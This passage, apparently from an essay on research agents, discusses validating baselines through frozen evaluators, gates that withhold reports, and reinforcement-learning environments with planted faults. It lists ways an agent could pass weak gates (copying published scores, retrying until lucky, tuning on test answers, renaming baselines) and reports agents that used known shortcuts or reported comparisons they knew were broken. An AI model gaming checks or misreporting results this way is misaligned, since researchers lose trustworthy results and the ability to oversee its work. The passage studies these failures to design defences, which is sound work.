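| Model | Published AUC | Reproduced AUC | Published lead over FM | Reproduced lead over FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFormer | 0.8865 | 0.8522 | 0.0380 | 0.0548 |
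| DIN | 0.8848 | 0.8470 | 0.0363 | 0.0496 |
| DHEN | 0.8790 | 0.8436 | 0.0305 | 0.0462 |
| Wukong | 0.8765 | 0.8413 | 0.0280 | 0.0439 |
| FM | 0.8485 | 0.7974 | – | – |

Zhuang and colleagues point out that the ranking matches the published one and that every model still beats the FM baseline. But FM scored 0.051 below its published score, while the other models scored only 0.034 to 0.038 below theirs, so their leads over FM are 37% to 57% larger than published. Different data preparation may have hurt FM more than the newer models, or the agents may have undertuned it. A gate that compares FM with its published score would have stopped this result, but one that compares only rankings lets it through.

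### Frozen metrics and blind sub-agents

*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) recommends running checks with known results before the search begins. In its framework, PhysKit, the researcher and the agent agree on a goal and on an evaluator, the program that scores each attempt, and freeze both so that the agent cannot change them. They then test the evaluator on known controls and run a baseline with a known result through the whole pipeline.

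Reed and colleagues recommend leaving verification to sub-agents that never see the first agent's reasoning, since a plausible but wrong argument could mislead them too. They also suggest using a different model for these sub-agents. An automatic script prevents the agent from recording a refuted result as its current best.

In one of their projects, an agent tried to improve a neural network that reconstructs electric currents from magnetic images. Before changing anything, it tried to reproduce the existing network's published results. It had to correct some subtle differences and audit the original saved models before the numbers matched. It was therefore comparing against a baseline known to work when it later reported an error 33% lower than the existing network's.

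Another project showed that a frozen metric can still reward the wrong thing. The agent searched for sequences of control pulses that keep quantum states stable. The sequence that scored best on the metric beat a lower-scoring one in only two of 23 tests under varied conditions. Reed and colleagues found this because they had planned those tests in addition to freezing the metric.

All six PhysKit projects produced useful results, but the researchers chose the projects themselves and sometimes stepped in. In one project, they corrected the agent's physics twice. They haven't yet assessed PhysKit quantitatively, so it isn't known which of its safeguards matter.

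### A gate that withholds the report

A gate aimed squarely at broken baselines would withhold the report until the baseline passes. Take the baseline from the earlier example, which should have an accuracy of 75.7%, give or take 1.0 points:

```
Fixed in advance, where the agent cannot edit it:
    reference = 0.757   tolerance = 0.010
    seeds = 5           attempts = 2

When the agent submits a report:
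    retrain the baseline from the submitted code, on new seeds
    compute its accuracy from the raw predictions
    release the report if
        the average is within the tolerance, and
        it clearly beats a trivial predictor, and
        the comparison used this same code and data
    otherwise release only "baseline not validated",
        with the results of every attempt
```

This gate would have stopped the Dreamer experiment and very probably the load-forecasting paper. It needs to give the agent an acceptable option other than passing, because about one sound baseline in twenty will miss a 95% tolerance by chance, and an agent without that option would be under pressure to pass by any means.

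Simpler versions are easy to satisfy without validating anything:

| What the gate requires | How an agent could pass |
|---|---|
| A baseline score in the results file | Copy the published number into the file |
| One run in which the baseline reaches its reference score | Test a downloaded checkpoint, then compare the method with a badly trained copy |
| A score within a tolerance that the agent sets | Choose a low reference score or a wide tolerance |
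| Any number of attempts | Repeat the run until it passes by luck |
| A match on test data the agent can see | Tune the baseline on the test answers |
| Validation of everything called a "baseline" | Call it a "reference run" instead |

Unlimited attempts let a defective baseline pass by chance. If it has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. None of these tricks requires an intention to deceive, since an agent told to get past a failed check may make the smallest change that works.

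Even the strict gate needs a reference score, which a new dataset doesn't have. It also checks only the baseline, so it would miss a fault in the method's arm or in test data that both arms share.

### A training environment with planted faults

Training could teach an agent to look for faults that nobody has written a gate for. In reinforcement learning, the agent would run many small experiments and be rewarded based on how it handled each one. The builders of the training environment need to know which controls are broken, so they would have to break them on purpose.

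Developers could take a sound experiment and make a copy with one planted fault, keeping the data and random seeds the same. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such pairs to study faults in training programs. Most of the faults did not show up in the learning curve or in a clean evaluation afterwards, so the sound version is a much better reference than the faulty run's own output. In a training environment, the sound version would supply the score that the baseline should reach and the gain that the agent should report.

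The agent has to be trained on both copies of each experiment, the one with the fault and the one without. If every experiment had a fault, the agent could earn the full reward by always raising an alarm, and if none did, by never raising one. With equal numbers of each, either habit is right half the time. A stricter score counts a success only when the agent handles both members of a pair correctly, so always raising the alarm and never raising it both score zero. An agent that raises it at random with probability q succeeds on q(1 − q) of the pairs on average, which is at most a quarter.

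The builders also have to confirm that each fault takes effect. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes an experiment that planted faults in agents' tools, including silent ones that shifted a returned number by 20% to 60%. Two of the other fault types took effect in only 71% and 74% of their trials. If the builders of a training environment labeled such trials as faulty, they would penalize an agent for correctly reporting a sound result. They could avoid most of these labeling errors by running both copies in advance and discarding pairs whose baselines score the same within noise.

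The faults used in training must vary, or the agent will learn to recognise them instead of testing for them. If every broken baseline came from `strict=False`, the agent would only need to search for that line. Some sound baselines should score low because the data are hard, and some broken ones should score plausibly, so that the agent doesn't learn simply to distrust low scores. Whole types of fault, such as treatment leaking into the control, should also be kept out of training. Good results on those types would be evidence that the agent had learned to validate controls in general.

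*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) screens for shortcuts at each difficulty level of its 27 families of simulated experiments. A level is used only if, on 64 trial instances, a scripted ideal solver succeeds at least 75% of the time, the best strategy that avoids the intended reasoning succeeds at most 25% of the time, and every known shortcut succeeds at most 35% of the time. The builders of an environment with broken baselines could similarly test scripts that search for suspicious lines of code or flag every low score, and remove the levels on which these scripts succeed.

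### Rewarding the repair

Rewarding an agent for writing that it has validated the baseline would be a mistake, because agents can write about a baseline without acting on what they write, as the load-forecasting agent did.

An agent's wording is also hard to grade. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a supervisor tells the agent to change a measured accuracy from 0.71 to 0.85. Kimi K2.6 did not change the number and explained that doing so would be scientific misconduct. It failed the task because its answer lacked the phrases the automatic grader checked for, such as "cannot", "refuse" or "will not". Training on that grader would teach an agent to use those phrases.

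A better reward would depend on the repaired experiment. After the agent fixes the baseline, the environment would rerun both arms with new seeds and compare the results with those of the sound copy. The agent would earn the reward if the baseline reaches its proper score and the reported gain is close to the true one. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a similar method for ordinary software bugs, in which an agent receives a program with a planted bug and earns a reward only if all the tests pass after its repair. Its failed repairs become new, harder bugs. A silently broken baseline has no such tests, so the environment needs the sound copy.

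Some faults can't be repaired with the data or computing time available. In those cases, the environment should accept a correct report of the fault, or the agent will learn not to report faults it can't fix.

### How sure should an agent be before it raises a flag?

The rewards also determine how much suspicion is enough. As an illustration, suppose that the agent either flags the baseline as broken or reports the comparison as sound:

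| | Baseline is broken | Baseline is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Agent flags it | +1 | −c |
| Agent reports the comparison | −L | +1 |

If p is the probability of a fault, the expected rewards are

flag: p − (1 − p)c

report: (1 − p) − pL

Flagging pays if p − (1 − p)c > (1 − p) − pL. Collecting the terms with p gives p(2 + c + L) > 1 + c, or

p > (1 + c) / (2 + c + L)

With c = 1 and L = 3, the threshold is 1/3. If a false flag and a report on a broken control carry the same penalty, it is 1/2. If the scorer can't recognise broken controls and gives +1 for every report, then L = −1 and the threshold is 1, so flagging never scores higher than reporting, and an agent trained that way would learn to report everything.

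The threshold alone doesn't make an agent run any tests. Suppose again that 20% of baselines are broken. With c = 1 and L = 3, an agent that checks nothing should report everything, for an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Now give it the positive control from the earlier example, which passes 95% of working set-ups and 10% of broken ones. If the agent flags every failure, its average reward is

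0.18 − 0.04 + 0.76 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.84

The terms are correct flags, false flags, sound reports and reports on broken controls. Running the test is worth 0.64 per experiment, so the agent should learn to run it as long as the environment deducts less than that for computing time.

The share of experiments that are faulty also affects when the agent should flag a baseline. If half of the training experiments are broken, the agent should flag a baseline whenever the evidence is at least half as likely with a fault as without one. If only 20% are broken in real use, it should flag a baseline only when the evidence is at least twice as likely with a fault as without one. An agent that kept using the training threshold would raise too many false alarms. Varying the share during training, and telling the agent roughly what it is, might prevent this.

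### What training has achieved so far

The closest published result is from Lorup, who used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model to replicate findings in a simulated laboratory. The model had access to a quality-control log, and in some cases the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. After training, its success rate on new cases of the same kind rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. With the same tools and output-length limits, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much stronger general model, reached 44.6% at low reasoning effort and 37.1% at its default effort.

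With more room to reason, Flash scored 0.849 on a broader test of laboratory data analysis, compared with the trained model's 0.605. The trained model also failed one of the safeguards that Lorup had preregistered for that test. The jump to 72.1% comes from a single training run, and the new cases were from the same family as the training cases. In a further run, Lorup divided the training between replication and comparing methods, and the model improved at both. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to handle evidence carefully in a narrow setting, but not yet that the skill carries over to a neural-network baseline with an unfamiliar bug.

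Lorup also fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts at the main set of puzzles, but this had a much smaller effect. The model's success rate on the families it had trained on rose from 9.0% to 14.8%, partly because it formatted its actions correctly more often.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that verifying research agents' behaviour is often the bottleneck in training them, and that reward hacking is the common failure. Planting faults makes verification easier, but only for the faults someone thought to plant.

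### Is the problem in the model or in the safeguards?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model matters far more than the harness. In their tests, pass rates differed by 24 percentage points between the best and worst models, but by only about 3 between harnesses. Without the three older models, the gap between models is still 11 points. Prasad and colleagues also found no significant effect when they moved two models to a different harness. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted its own evidence much less often than Opus 5 did in the same harness.

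But none of these comparisons included a harness with a gate that withholds the report until the baseline passes. Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes Agent and Claude Code are general tools for running a model. Swapping one for another tests only whether the ordinary differences between them matter, so these results provide little evidence about gates.

The case for external checks is strongest when the agent already knows about the fault. Most agents in *BAITBENCH* recognised the shortcut and used it anyway, and the load-forecasting agent knew that its LSTM was broken. A gate that compared the LSTM with a persistence forecast would have been enough and would have taken an afternoon to write.

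Gates are much weaker against faults that nobody anticipated. At Kuaishou, repeated checking barely improved the match between code and plan. FARS had a contract, a review agent and a completeness check, but nearly a third of its reviews still listed weak baselines as a problem. Stricter gates would have caught some of these cases, but someone has to know in advance what each baseline should score.

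It therefore makes sense to build gates now for the tests that a program can run, such as comparing a baseline with its reference score, regardless of how training turns out. These gates require few resources and would hardly hinder a better model. But on a new dataset with no reference score, someone still has to choose a known case that the experiment should reproduce. A gate can only enforce that choice, so the choice itself depends on the researcher or on how well the model has been trained to treat its own baseline as possibly broken.
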